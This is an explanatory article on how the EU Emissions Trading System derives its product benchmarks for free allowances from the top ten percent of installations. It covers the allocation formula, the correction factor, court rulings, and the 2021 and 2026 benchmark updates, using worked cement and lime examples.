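# How the EU Emissions Trading System set product benchmarks from its top ten percent of installations

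## Free allowances and the purpose of a benchmark

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It started in 2005 and operates in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It covers more than 11,000 power stations and industrial plants and around 500 airlines, according to the European Commission's *Update of benchmark values for the years 2021* (2021). EU law caps their total annual emissions and lowers the cap over time. According to López Hernández's briefing for the European Parliament, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, emissions in 2025 were less than half their 2005 level, against a target of a 62 percent cut by 2030.

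Each permit, called an allowance, gives the right to emit one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Each year the operator of an installation, the system's word for a plant, reports its emissions and surrenders one allowance for every tonne. Operators buy more allowances if they have too few and can sell any they don't need. If an allowance costs €80, a plant that can avoid a tonne for €30 will do so and sell the allowance, perhaps to a plant where avoiding a tonne would cost €200. Trading determines which plants cut their emissions within the total set by the cap.

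Operators either buy allowances, at government auctions or from each other, or receive them free. Auctioning has been the default since 2013, and López Hernández puts the revenue up to 2025 at more than €258 billion. Companies that only generate electricity mostly have to buy their allowances. Manufacturers still get a large part of what they need free, because a steelworks that pays for carbon may lose business to one abroad that does not, and the emissions would then move abroad too. The EU calls this carbon leakage. When the Commission proposed its latest rules in May 2026, it expected free allocation to keep covering around 75 percent of industry's emissions on average, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*.

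### Allocation by past emissions

From 2005 to 2012, national governments handed out the free allowances. Each drew up a plan for its own plants and usually based a factory's allocation on its past emissions. This was practical, since the figures existed and no operator faced a sudden bill.

It also meant that the plant with the worst record got the most allowances. A company that had replaced an old kiln before the base years received fewer than a competitor that had put the job off. Governments wrote one plan for 2005-2007 and another for 2008-2012, so a manager had some reason to fear that cutting emissions during the first plan would reduce the plant's allowances under the second. Each government also had a motive to be generous, because the allowances were valuable and its companies competed with companies in other countries.

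Even after the national plans ended, Germany proposed extra allowances for seven installations in its figures for 2013-2020, to spare them undue hardship. The European Commission refused in its *Commission Decision of 5 September 2013 concerning national implementation measures* (2013), arguing that more allowances for some plants would distort competition and that the legislator had deliberately adopted a single set of rules for the whole Union from 2013.

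### The formula

Under those rules a plant's free allocation for a year is a product of four numbers:

free allocation = benchmark value × activity level × leakage factor × correction factor

The benchmark value is a number of allowances per tonne of a defined product, such as ammonia or float glass. The Commission derives it from the emissions intensity (tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of product) of the most efficient ten percent of plants. It is the same for every plant that makes the product, whatever fuel or technique it uses. There are 52 product benchmarks, and two fallback benchmarks, for heat and for fuel, cover most of what remains. Many installations make several products, so the rules divide an installation into sub-installations, one for each benchmark, and apply the formula to each.

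The activity level is past output. In Phase 3 (2013 to 2020), it changed only if a plant significantly changed its capacity or largely stopped producing. In Phase 4 (2021 to 2030), the authorities adjust it when a two-year average of output moves by 15 percent or more. The Commission checks the calculation. In 2013, it objected to one Czech installation's allocation because the figure did not equal the benchmark for hot metal (liquid iron from a blast furnace) times the plant's reported output.

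The leakage factor is 100 percent for sectors that the EU considers at serious risk of carbon leakage, and much lower for the rest. Since 2026, a further multiplier has applied to certain goods, including cement and steel. It falls to zero by 2034, as a charge on the carbon content of imports replaces free allocation.

The formula does not include a plant's own current emissions, so two plants with the same output of the same product get the same number of free allowances, even if one emits more.

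### The correction factor

Each plant's claim to free allowances is calculated from its own benchmark and output, so the claims together could exceed what the cap leaves after the allowances that governments have to auction. The law therefore limits the total number of free allowances. If the claims exceed that limit, the Commission divides the limit by the total claims to get the correction factor, officially called the cross-sectoral correction factor. Every plant then receives that percentage of what the other three terms would have given it.

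To set the limit for 2013, the Commission calculated the share of 2005-2007 emissions that came from plants other than electricity generators, which was 34.78 percent. It applied that share to a total of 1.977 billion allowances and added 121.7 million for activities that joined the system in 2013, giving a limit of 809.3 million. The factor for that year, 94.27 percent, implies claims of roughly 858 million. The Commission counted the claims before applying the leakage factors, which made both the claims and the resulting cut larger. After 2013 the limit shrank each year along with the cap, while the claims stayed about the same because they were based on past output, so the factor fell every year.

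Several operators went to court, arguing that the limit should have been higher. On 28 April 2016 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the factor, but found that the Commission had set the limit too high. When calculating the part of the limit meant for newcomers, the Commission had included emissions from activities that were new to the system in 2013, even at plants that had belonged to it for years. The Commission removed those emissions and published lower factors in *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/126* (2017).

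| Year | Original factor (2013 decision) | Revised factor (2017 decision) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 94.27% | 89.21% |
| 2014 | 92.63% | 87.66% |
| 2015 | 90.98% | 86.09% |
| 2016 | 89.30% | 84.51% |
| 2017 | 87.61% | 82.91% |
| 2018 | 85.90% | 81.29% |
| 2019 | 84.17% | 79.65% |
| 2020 | 82.44% | 78.01% |

The revision did not affect most plants, because the Court limited its judgment to allocation decisions taken or changed from 1 March 2017, and nearly every plant already had its decision for the whole period. The lower factors would have removed about 330 million allowances if they had applied to every plant from the start, according to *Questions and Answers on the decision revising the cross-sectoral correction factor (CSCF)*, a note published with the revision.

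López Hernández describes the factor as falling from 94.27 percent in 2013 to 78.01 percent in 2020, with an average cut of close to 14 percent, a figure that often appears in summaries. The two endpoints come from different columns of the table. Averaging the original factors up to 2016 and the revised ones from 2017 gives a cut of 13.9 percent, but a plant that kept its original decision went from 94.27 to 82.44 percent, an average cut of 11.6 percent. For most of industry, 11.6 percent is probably the right figure.

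Phase 4 has a simpler limit. The law reserves 57 percent of allowances for auction, which leaves 43 percent to give out for free. For 2021 that came to 675.8 million, less 32.5 million for a fund that supports clean technology. A reserve of 3 percent of all allowances was available if claims exceeded the limit. Claims did not exceed it, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/927* (2021) set the factor at 100 percent for 2021-2025, which means no cut.

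The correction factor for free allocation is also 100 percent for 2026-2030, though with a much smaller margin. The amount available falls from 432 million allowances in 2026 to 319 million in 2030. To avoid a cut, the European Commission is counting on 126 million allowances left over from the previous five years and 289 million of the 368 million in the reserve, according to its *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1862 de la Comisión* (2026).

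### Two cement plants

Clinker is the burnt limestone product that cement makers grind into cement. Take two plants that each make 1 million tonnes of it a year. The cleaner one emits 0.70 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker and the dirtier one 0.85. The benchmark is 0.693, the value for grey clinker in 2021-2025. Assume that output matches the activity level, that the leakage and correction factors are both 100 percent, and that an allowance costs €80. The price is only an assumption, and real ones move a good deal: ESMA, in *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), recorded a fall of 29 percent over three months early in 2026. (ESMA is the EU's financial markets regulator.)

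Each plant receives 693,000 free allowances. The cleaner plant emits 700,000 tonnes, so it buys 7,000 allowances for €560,000. The dirtier plant emits 850,000 tonnes and buys 157,000 for €12.56 million.

Now suppose that each finds a way to emit one tonne less while making the same amount of clinker. Each buys one allowance fewer and saves €80. The saving would be the same for a plant already below the benchmark, which would have one more allowance to sell. (Emitting less by making less clinker is another matter, because a large enough drop in output lowers the activity level and takes free allowances away.)

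If the same 1,386,000 allowances were instead handed out in proportion to past emissions, and those emissions were the same as today's, each plant would get allowances for 89.4 percent of what it emits. The cleaner plant would receive about 626,000 and the dirtier one about 760,000. The table adds a third case, in which both plants have to buy all their allowances.

| Rule | Cleaner plant buys | Dirtier plant buys | Difference in yearly bill | Saved by cutting one more tonne |
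|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free allowances | 700,000 | 850,000 | €12.0 million | €80 |
| Past emissions | 74,065 | 89,935 | €1.3 million | €80 if the base years never change |
| Benchmark | 7,000 | 157,000 | €12.0 million | €80 |

Allocation by past emissions can seriously weaken the incentive to cut emissions, depending on the condition in the last column. If the base years are fixed for good, a plant's free allowances are a lump sum and each tonne cut saves the full €80. If the next plan uses today's emissions, a plant that makes a lasting cut of one tonne a year will lose 0.894 free allowances a year once that plan begins. Those allowances are worth about €72, which leaves only about €8 of the saving. A benchmark mostly avoids this problem, because a plant outside the top ten percent cannot lower the benchmark by cutting its emissions, and a plant inside it moves the average by only part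 of its own cut.

A plant that emits more than its benchmark breaks no rule. The benchmark determines how many free allowances the plant receives per unit of output, and its owner can buy more to cover the remaining emissions. The European Commission states that benchmarks are "no regulatory limits". Most plants emit more than their benchmark. Among oil refineries, the median intensity in 2016-2017 was 0.0312 tonnes of CO2 per unit of output, more than a third above the 2021-2025 benchmark of 0.0228.

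### Three meanings of "reward"

López Hernández writes that the benchmarks are meant to reward the sub-installations with the best emissions performance. The cement example suggests that a cleaner plant could be rewarded in three senses, and that it can easily be rewarded in one sense but not another.

Under the benchmark, the cleaner plant's carbon bill is €12 million a year lower than the other plant's. Allocation by past emissions would have left it only €1.3 million ahead. But the gap would also be €12 million under full auctioning, because the benchmark gives both plants the same 693,000 free allowances, worth €55.4 million. Compared with full auctioning, then, the benchmark adds no reward for being clean. It protects industry from most of the carbon bill while preserving the difference between plants, which the older method nearly eliminated.

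The correction factor does not change this difference either. At the original 2020 value of 82.44 percent, each plant would have had to buy about 121,700 more allowances, which would have raised the cleaner plant's purchases from 7,000 to about 128,700. In Phase 4, a cut would favour the cleanest plants, because those that emit less than the average of the top ten percent are exempt from it. With the factor at 100 percent until 2030, the exemption currently has no effect.

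The benchmark does not give either plant a stronger reason to cut its next tonne of emissions. Both save €80 by doing so, because that is the price of an allowance. The European Commission reasons that the benchmark encourages cost-effective cuts because efficient plants need not, in principle, buy allowances, while those above the benchmark must. This confuses the total cost of buying allowances with the incentive to cut the next tonne. Having to buy 157,000 allowances makes the dirtier plant poorer, but does not make its next tonne more worth cutting than its rival's. The benchmark's contribution is to preserve the existing incentive, which is an advantage over allocation by past emissions with moving base years, but not over auctioning.

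The remaining sense is an effect on investment or market share, which arithmetic alone cannot establish. A new kiln that cut the dirtier plant's emissions from 0.85 to 0.70 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker would save it €12 million a year at a carbon price of €80, or €8.5 million after a price fall like the one in early 2026. Whether the investment pays depends on the cost of the kiln and the carbon prices the owner expects over the coming decades. The cleaner plant, whose carbon costs are €12 lower per tonne of clinker, might undercut its rival or keep its prices unchanged and take the profit. If it has no spare capacity, it could not serve many new customers anyway. Free allocation has also reduced the dirtier plant's carbon bill from €68 million to €12.56 million, which may be keeping it open.

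## The first benchmarks, set in 2011 from 2007-2008 data

All the benchmark values in use today derive from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 April 2011 determining transitional Union-wide rules* (2011), usually cited as Decision 2011/278/EU. The underlying directive required the Commission to start from the average performance of the most efficient ten percent of installations in each sector in 2007 and 2008, and to set benchmarks for products rather than inputs. It left open questions such as what counts as one product, which emissions to attribute to it, and where to get the figures, since plants had never had to report their output.

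The Commission paid three research groups, Ecofys, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and the Öko-Institut, to work out a method. They delivered it in November 2009, with a separate report for each sector. The Decision follows the method's main principles, but several of the benchmark values changed a lot between the reports and the Decision.

### Products and their boundaries

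More benchmarks would have covered more emissions, but each one needed its own definition and data. According to the Fraunhofer Institute's report on chemicals, *Methodology for the free allocation of emission allowances in the EU ETS* (2009), eight product groups accounted for about 80 percent of the sector's emissions, while covering every process would have taken several hundred benchmarks. The institute therefore concentrated on the largest emitters and left most of the remainder to the fallback benchmarks. *Benchmarking als Methode der Zuteilung von Zertifikaten* (Eichhammer, 2009), a presentation on behalf of the three groups, lists the criteria for splitting a sector into products: how far their emissions intensities differ, how much each contributes to the emissions of the sector and of the whole system, and how many plants make it. The Decision set benchmarks for 52 products. The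 Commission estimated that they covered around 75 percent of the emissions eligible for free allowances, with about 20 percent under the heat benchmark and 5 percent under the fuel benchmark.

A benchmark must also define which production steps count, because that choice affects a plant's emissions intensity. For adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, the European Commission's *Guidance Document n°9 on the harmonized free allocation methodology for the EU-ETS* (2011) includes the acid plant, the unit that destroys its nitrous oxide (a strong greenhouse gas) and the steam that both consume, but excludes making the ingredients. The aluminium benchmark covers electrolysis but not casting or the production of the carbon anodes.

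Emissions from producing heat count towards the product that uses the heat, even if a neighbouring company runs the boiler, so a plant cannot improve its figure by outsourcing its steam. Electricity gets no free allowances, which creates a similar problem for products that can be made using either fuel or electricity. A plant could have moved up the ranking by switching to electric heating while a power station elsewhere emitted the CO2. The Commission therefore included emissions from electricity when it set the benchmarks for these products, but gave free allowances only for the share that came from fuel.

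### One product, one benchmark

Each product has one benchmark, regardless of the fuel, technique or raw material used or the plant's location. Eichhammer also lists plant size, plant age and local climate among the factors that do not change the benchmark. If one product can directly replace another, both have the same benchmark.

The European Lime Association (EuLA) wanted separate benchmarks for vertical and horizontal lime kilns. Both make lime by heating limestone to drive off its CO2, but vertical kilns mostly need 3.6 to 4.7 gigajoules of heat per tonne, and horizontal kilns need 5.1 to 9.2. Ecofys' *Methodology for the free allocation of emission allowances in the EU ETS* (2009), the report on lime, sets out the association's arguments, the most serious of which concerned the size of the stone. Vertical kilns need lumps larger than about 40 millimetres, while horizontal kilns can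 burn smaller pieces. According to EuLA, horizontal kilns allowed the use of a further 37.8 percent of the stone at a typical site.

Ecofys was not persuaded that horizontal kilns needed a separate benchmark. Small stones have other uses, and horizontal kilns made only about a fifth of Europe's lime. In the United States they are standard because of economies of scale, which suggests that companies choose them for reasons unrelated to saving limestone. A separate benchmark would have favoured every horizontal kiln, including those not justified by saving limestone.

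EuLA's proposal would have given vertical kilns 0.279 free allowances per tonne of lime for their fuel emissions and horizontal kilns 0.432. If a company replaced a horizontal kiln with a vertical one, and each emitted exactly at its benchmark, its emissions would fall by 0.153 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of lime. Its free allocation would fall by the same amount once recalculated for the new kiln, so the company would have paid for the kiln without saving anything on allowances. With one benchmark for both kiln types, it would save the full 0.153 allowances per tonne.

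Ecofys also argued that the two benchmarks would differ by less than 20 percent, too little to justify the extra complexity. EuLA's figures support that estimate. Adding the 0.785 tonnes that the limestone releases brings the totals to 1.064 and 1.217 tonnes, a gap of 14 percent. But the small gap doesn't seem to me a good enough reason on its own, because fuel emissions, the part an operator can change, differ by 55 percent.

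Ecofys proposed separate benchmarks for lime and for dolime, its equivalent made from dolomite, because they are chemically different products. That difference was enough even though the draft values, 0.985 and 1.113, were only 13 percent apart.

### Figures from the industry

No law yet required plants to provide the data, so European industry associations collected it from their members voluntarily. Each association wrote a "sector rule book" under Commission guidance. Independent verifiers checked the data "to the extent necessary", in the Decision's words. Consultants examined the rule books, checked whether the results were plausible and looked for figures from plants outside the associations.

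The associations' members stood to gain from a higher benchmark, and some early exchanges were difficult. Ecofys asked EuLA for up-to-date emissions per tonne of lime and did not get them. EuLA preferred to multiply the energy use of the best kilns by the carbon content of an average fuel mix, which would have removed any credit for burning a cleaner fuel. It also said its existing emissions curve was unreliable because some plants reported less CO2 than is chemically possible, probably by counting half-burnt material as lime. Its consultant did not feel able to challenge the companies' declarations. Ecofys used 2006 data instead and estimated the fuel part of the benchmark at 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of lime, while EuLA's figure was 0.279 even for the more efficient kiln type.

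The data for ammonia were better, but the result still depended on how the analysts handled them. The fertiliser makers' association supplied figures for 35 of Europe's roughly 55 plants and ranked them by energy use, which gave a benchmark of 1.48 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of ammonia. The Fraunhofer Institute pointed out that the directive called for a ranking by emissions, and this lowered the value to 1.46. The association also wanted to drop the two best plants as outliers, because they exported unusual amounts of steam and the standard conversion factor gave them too much credit for it. Dropping them raised the value to 1.61, even with the plants ranked by emissions. For a plant making 500,000 tonnes a year, the difference between 1.46 and 1.61 is 75,000 allowances annually.

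The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011) describes the product benchmarks as the outcome of fact-based data collection "leaving no room for discretion". The ammonia figures make that hard to accept, because a defensible decision about two plants was enough to move the benchmark by 10 percent, without any falsified data.

### From a curve to a number

To build a benchmark curve, analysts line the plants up from the lowest emissions intensity to the highest. They then take the first ten percent and calculate the arithmetic mean. If *n* plants are on the curve, *k* of them make up the top ten percent, and *e*₁ is the intensity of the cleanest plant, the formula is:

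top-ten-percent average = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ) / *k*

Every plant counts equally, however much it produces. The lime industry's older curves plotted cumulative output on the horizontal axis, but Ecofys wanted the number of installations.

This procedure set the benchmark for grey cement clinker at 0.766 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. Eichhammer counted 268 clinker plants, so the top ten percent would be about 27 if all of them supplied data. Of the 0.766 tonnes, about 0.51 comes from forming lime, which releases 0.785 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and makes up roughly 65 percent of clinker. Fuel accounts for the remaining 0.25 tonnes or so, and the leading plants could differ from the others mainly in this part, by using more efficient kilns or by burning biomass, which counts as zero-emission under the system.

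A benchmark set at the average of the best ten percent is stricter than one set at the tenth percentile. If the best four of 40 plants emit 0.60, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76 tonnes, the tenth percentile is 0.76, but the average is 0.70. Only two of the 40 plants meet that average, and the other two in the best four have to buy allowances. A single very clean plant can lower the average a lot, which is why the fertiliser makers cared so much about their two outliers.

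EUbusiness' *Emissions trading* (2011), a reprint of the Commission's questions and answers on the Decision, calls the benchmarks "achievable by definition" because they come from real plants. This is true in a narrow sense for a benchmark taken straight from a curve, since the cleanest plant can never emit more per tonne of product than the average of its group. It doesn't show whether a plant in the middle of the curve could meet the benchmark, or at what cost.

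### Where the 54 values came from

Not every benchmark had a usable curve. The European Commission later gave this breakdown of all 54 values:

| Basis of the value | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data, without a restriction to single-product plants | 29 | Grey cement clinker, ammonia |
| Plant data, from single-product plants only | 14 | Lime, tissue, glass bottles |
| Technical literature | 7 | Coke, hot metal, newsprint, heat, fuel |
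| Another benchmark | 4 | Aromatics, hydrogen, synthesis gas, coated fine paper |

The restriction to single-product plants avoided dividing one site's emissions among several products, but it left out plants that may differ from those included. In the lime industry, for example, the same kilns often make lime and dolime in turn. The Decision itself names only 12 benchmarks with this restriction, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

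The Commission derived the benchmarks for aromatics, hydrogen and synthesis gas from the refinery benchmark, so that a refinery and a chemical plant making the same substance would be treated the same. Refineries make many fuels at once from linked processes, so their benchmark needed an artificial product. The Commission gave each type of process unit a weight based on its typical emissions relative to crude distillation. A refinery's output is the weighted sum across its process units, measured in "CO2-weighted tonnes".

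The values from literature are based on the EU's reference documents on best available techniques, which it compiles for pollution permits. For coke and hot metal, the Commission lacked data on waste gases, heat exports and electricity, so it calculated what an efficient plant should emit. Such calculations can depend heavily on accounting choices. *EUにおけるベンチマーク策定の検討*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, summarises the consultants' 2009 drafts, which gave 0.090 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coke and 1.286 per tonne of hot metal. The final values were 0.286 and 1.328. The draft value for coke was also based on best available techniques, so the threefold increase can hardly reflect new evidence about plants. It more likely reflects the treatment of waste gases, because the Commission decided to count much of their carbon towards the product that generates them.

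### Heat, fuel and Poland's objection

The heat and fuel benchmarks are based on burning natural gas, not on the top ten percent of installations. The fuel benchmark is 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, which is what natural gas emits when burned to release that much energy. The heat benchmark assumes a boiler that is 90 percent efficient, so it is 56.1 divided by 0.9, or 62.3 tonnes per terajoule of heat delivered.

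The Impact Assessment compared six possible values for heat:

| Basis for the heat benchmark | Tonnes of CO2 per terajoule |
|---|---|
| Average fuel mix and average efficiency | 75.2 |
| Natural gas, 90% efficiency (chosen) | 62.3 |
| Natural gas, 93% efficiency | 60.3 |
| Natural gas, 90% efficiency, less a tenth for expected progress | 56.1 |
| Average of the most efficient ten percent | 6.4 |
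| Biomass | 0 |

Applying the product rule to heat would have produced a benchmark about a tenth as high as the one the Commission chose, because the best-performing installations burned mostly biomass and waste gases. Assuming a price of €16 per allowance, the Impact Assessment estimated that the strictest options would cost food, drink and tobacco manufacturers up to €155 million more a year, and pulp and paper manufacturers up to €109 million more. The Decision justifies basing the benchmark on natural gas because this is simple and transparent, and because the fuel is widely available and second-best for the climate.

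The fuel benchmark was even more lenient. The average fuel mix of all plants emitted an estimated 58.5 tonnes per terajoule, only 4 percent above the benchmark, while the best ten percent emitted close to zero. The Impact Assessment had said that the heat benchmark should be about as stringent as the general approach, but by its own figures both fallback benchmarks were more lenient.

Some countries that relied on coal had wanted separate benchmarks for each fuel, as had the sugar industry. Poland thought the benchmarks were too strict and took the Commission to the EU's General Court (case T-370/11). A single benchmark for all fuels is harder on coal users because coal emits more CO2 than gas for the same amount of heat. Hard coal emits roughly 95 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, or about 105 per terajoule of heat from a boiler that is 90 percent efficient. The heat benchmark provides free allowances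 for 59 percent of that, whereas an equally efficient gas boiler gets enough to cover all its emissions.

According to the Climate Litigation Database, Poland argued that the Commission had ignored the fuels available to each country, treated regions in different situations alike, imposed a disproportionate burden and exceeded its powers. The Court rejected all four arguments in March 2013. It accepted that plants using different fuels were in different situations, but found that using natural gas as a common reference "may be regarded as objectively justified". Courthouse News reported the Court's reasoning that separate benchmarks would not have encouraged lower emissions. As in the lime-kiln argument, a plant would have lost free allowances under separate benchmarks by switching from coal to gas.

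A spokesman for Poland's environment ministry told BBC News, in *EU court rebuffs Poland over CO2 emissions*, that something can look good in legal terms and still not work in real life. He had a point about the cost to companies, which cannot quickly replace coal where gas is scarce or expensive, and the ruling did not lower that cost. The EU addressed differences in national circumstances separately, by giving its poorer members 10 percent of the allowances to be auctioned and letting them spend the revenue on modernising their energy systems. That helps those countries without weakening plants' incentive to cut emissions, though the money does not have to reach the companies that lose allowances.

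### Ten percent of a short curve

Ten percent of 268 clinker plants is about 27, a reasonably large sample. In the 2016-2017 data, however, the curve for white cement clinker had 12 plants and the curve for sintered dolime, a heat-resistant material, had four, so ten percent was 1.2 plants and 0.4 plants respectively.

Neither the reasoning in the 2011 Decision nor the method the Commission published with its 2021 curves gives a rule for cases where ten percent of the installations is not a whole number. In its report, the Fraunhofer Institute takes the best four of 35 ammonia plants, says that 55 plants would mean the best six, and treats the top ten percent of five adipic acid plants as one plant. Ten percent of these numbers is 3.5, 5.5 and 0.5, so the institute may have rounded up every time or rounded to the nearest whole number. For white clinker, rounding up gives two plants and rounding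 to the nearest whole number gives one. The sintered dolime benchmark has to be based on at least one plant under any workable rule.

The institute worried mainly about confidentiality. If one plant determines the benchmark, publishing the value reveals that plant's emissions, and if two plants determine it, each can work out the other's. The institute concluded that a curve-based value needed at least three plants. For adipic acid, it therefore assumed that a plant destroys 94 percent of its nitrous oxide and proposed a benchmark of 5.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of acid. The chemical industry's association asked for 8.37 tonnes.

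The final value was 2.79. It should be one of the 43 benchmarks based on plant data, because it doesn't fit the Commission's descriptions of the other two groups. But a plant without controls produces about 300 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, equivalent to 93 tonnes of CO2 at the conversion rate used then, and 3 percent of 93 is exactly 2.79. The Commission may have kept the consultants' method and raised the assumed destruction rate to 97 percent, or the match could be a coincidence.

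A short curve also weakens the incentive to cut emissions, which benchmarks are supposed to protect. When 27 plants make up the top ten percent, one that cuts its intensity by 0.1 tonnes lowers the average by less than 0.004. If the top ten percent is a single plant, the same cut lowers the average by 0.1. At the next update, that plant could lose as many free allowances as its cut saved, up to the legal limit on how fast a benchmark may fall. Its competitors would lose the same number per tonne of product without having cut anything, so the leader might still come out ahead of them.

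## The revisions for 2021-2025 and 2026-2030

The 2011 benchmarks stayed in force until 2020, although they were based on how plants performed in 2007 and 2008. For Phase 4, the EU adopted a formula for updating them, which is set out in Article 10a of the Emissions Trading Directive (EUR-Lex, 2024). The Commission has applied the formula twice, in Regulation 2021/447 for 2021-2025 and in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (European Commission, 2026) for 2026-2030.

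### How the update works

For each benchmark, the Commission takes four steps:

1. It calculates the top-ten-percent average from new data.
2. It works out how far this average is below the starting value, in percent, and divides by the number of years since 2007-2008. The result is the annual reduction rate.
3. If the rate is outside the legal limits, it uses the nearest limit instead.
4. It multiplies the rate by the number of years from 2007-2008 to the middle of the new period, and takes that percentage off the starting value.

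If *B*₀ is the starting value, *A* the new average, *m* the number of years measured and *n* the number of years applied, then:

annual reduction rate *r* = (1 − *A* / *B*₀) / *m*, kept within the limits

new benchmark = *B*₀ × (1 − *n* × *r*)

| | 2021-2025 | 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data years | 2016-2017 | 2021-2022 |
| Years measured (*m*) | 9 | 14 |
| Years applied (*n*) | 15 | 20 |
| Limits on the annual rate | 0.2% to 1.6% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
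| Total cut from the starting value | 3% to 24% | 6% to 50% |

The formula includes the last step because the data are old by the time the Commission uses them. Measurements from 2021-2022 determine free allocation up to 2030, so the formula adds six years of progress at the same average rate. The rate doesn't compound, so 2.5 percent a year for 20 years cuts the benchmark by 50 percent, rather than about 40 percent with compounding.

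The minimum rate lowers a benchmark a little even if the leading plants have not improved. The maximum protects companies from losing too many free allowances at once. In May 2023, after the two data years had passed, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/959* widened the limits for the second update.

Both updates start from the 2011 value. The benchmark for 2021-2025 has no influence on the one for 2026-2030, which produces some surprising results.

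### Clinker and lime

The formula works much as one would expect for grey cement clinker, but not for lime. The table gives values for both products in both updates, in tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product.

| | Clinker, 2021-2025 | Clinker, 2026-2030 | Lime, 2021-2025 | Lime, 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Top-ten-percent average | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
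| Fall from the starting value | 5.7% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Calculated annual rate | 0.64% | 0.72% | 2.42% | 1.37% |
| Rate applied | 0.64% | 0.72% | 1.60% | 1.37% |
| Total cut | 9.6% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 27.4% |
| Benchmark | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.725 | 0.693 |

(For clinker in the first update, the Commission's own rate is 0.63 percent, probably because it used unrounded data.)

In 2016-2017, the leading clinker plants emitted an average of 0.044 tonnes less than the starting value of 0.766. Dividing this difference by 9 years and multiplying by 15 gives a cut of 0.073, so the benchmark for 2021-2025 is 0.693. By 2021-2022, the difference had grown to 0.077 tonnes. Dividing by 14 years and multiplying by 20 gives a cut of 0.110, so the benchmark for 2026-2030 is 0.656. The two benchmarks are 0.029 and 0.033 tonnes below the leading plants' average emissions in the years used for each update.

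The first projection was fairly accurate for clinker. At the pace measured up to 2016-2017, the top ten percent of installations would have reached 0.698 by 2021-2022, and their actual figure was slightly lower.

For lime, the same projection would have been far too low. At the pace of decline up to 2016-2017, the leaders' average would have reached 0.630 five years later, but it rose to 0.771. The benchmark still fell from 0.725 to 0.693, because the maximum rate had limited the first cut. Without a maximum, the first update would have set the benchmark at 0.607, and the second would have raised it to 0.693. Under the maximum, lime makers lost free allowances in 2026 because of progress that the leading plants had made before 2018 and had since partly reversed.

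The new lime benchmark is also close to impossible for an ordinary kiln to meet. The limestone alone releases 0.785 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of pure lime, and the benchmark is 12 percent below that. The lime that plants sell is not quite pure, so it releases somewhat less, but even a kiln that burned only biomass would probably need to capture some of its CO2. In 2011, the Commission could call the benchmarks achievable because they came from real plants. That argument no longer holds, because the formula now extends a trend six years past the data.

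### Averages that rose

Lime is one of 25 products, out of 52, whose top-ten-percent average rose between the two updates. The average fell for another 25 and stayed at zero for two kinds of pulp. A higher average does not necessarily mean that the best plants making that product got dirtier.

Comparisons between the two updates call for caution, partly because the Commission changed the amount of CO2 it assigns to heat. When a plant exports heat, the Commission subtracts a standard amount from the plant's emissions. This was 53.3 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule in the first update and 40.5 in the second, because the Commission derived it from the heat benchmark, which fell. An otherwise unchanged plant that exported the same amount of heat in both periods therefore has higher calculated emissions in the second, while one that buys heat of unknown origin has lower calculated emissions.

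Some product definitions changed too. The clinker benchmarks now include alternative binders, the sintered iron ore benchmark includes other kinds of ore lumps, and the hydrogen benchmark includes hydrogen made from water with electricity. The Commission also leaves out plants whose emissions it cannot separate from those of a neighbouring process, and these plants can differ between updates. The average for hydrogen doubled from 4.09 to 8.24 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. A change in which plants counted, or in how the Commission counted their emissions, is a more likely explanation than the best plants suddenly performing worse.

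### Above and below the average

The Commission still describes the benchmarks as reflecting the best ten percent. The annex to the 2026 Regulation lists that group's average beside the benchmark for each of the 52 products. The benchmark is higher than the average for 17 products and lower for the other 35.

Of the 17 higher values, 14 are at the legal maximum cut of 50 percent because the leading plants have cut their emissions by more than half since 2007-2008. For example, the leading adipic acid plants emit an average of 0.34 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of acid, 88 percent below the starting value of 2.79. The benchmark is 1.40, about four times that average. The benchmarks for nitric acid and most kinds of paper are also at the maximum cut.

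Aromatics and synthesis gas account for two more. By law, their benchmarks change by the same percentage as the refinery benchmark. The leading synthesis gas plants report emissions of only 0.002 tonnes per tonne, but their benchmark is 0.190 because refineries cut emissions much more slowly.

The last of the 17 is soda ash, a raw material for glass. The formula alone would give about 0.707, below the average of 0.748. The Commission then added 0.415 tonnes for what the Regulation calls "intermediary emissions", because the legal definition of emissions had changed. A tonne of pure soda ash contains 0.415 tonnes of chemically bound CO2, so the addition presumably represents carbon that leaves the plant in the product.

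The 35 lower values have three explanations:

- For 24 products, including clinker and lime, the annual rate was within the limits and the extra six years pushed the benchmark below the average.
- For six products, the leaders had cut their emissions by between 35 and 50 percent. That was fast enough to reach the maximum rate, but half the starting value was still lower than their average. Mineral wool and tissue paper are among them.
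- For five products, the leaders had improved by less than 4.2 percent or had got worse, and the minimum cut of 6 percent applied. They are hot metal, aluminium, ammonia, plaster and S-PVC, a common plastic.

A benchmark below the leaders' average can cost an efficient plant a noticeable amount. The leading makers of clay pavers emit an average of 0.133 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, but their benchmark is 0.108, so a plant at that average has to buy allowances for 19 percent of its emissions. López Hernández writes that only the most efficient ten percent of plants receive all their allowances free. That is a reasonable summary of the principle, but the actual share is probably smaller among paver makers and can be much larger for products whose leaders emit far less than the benchmark.

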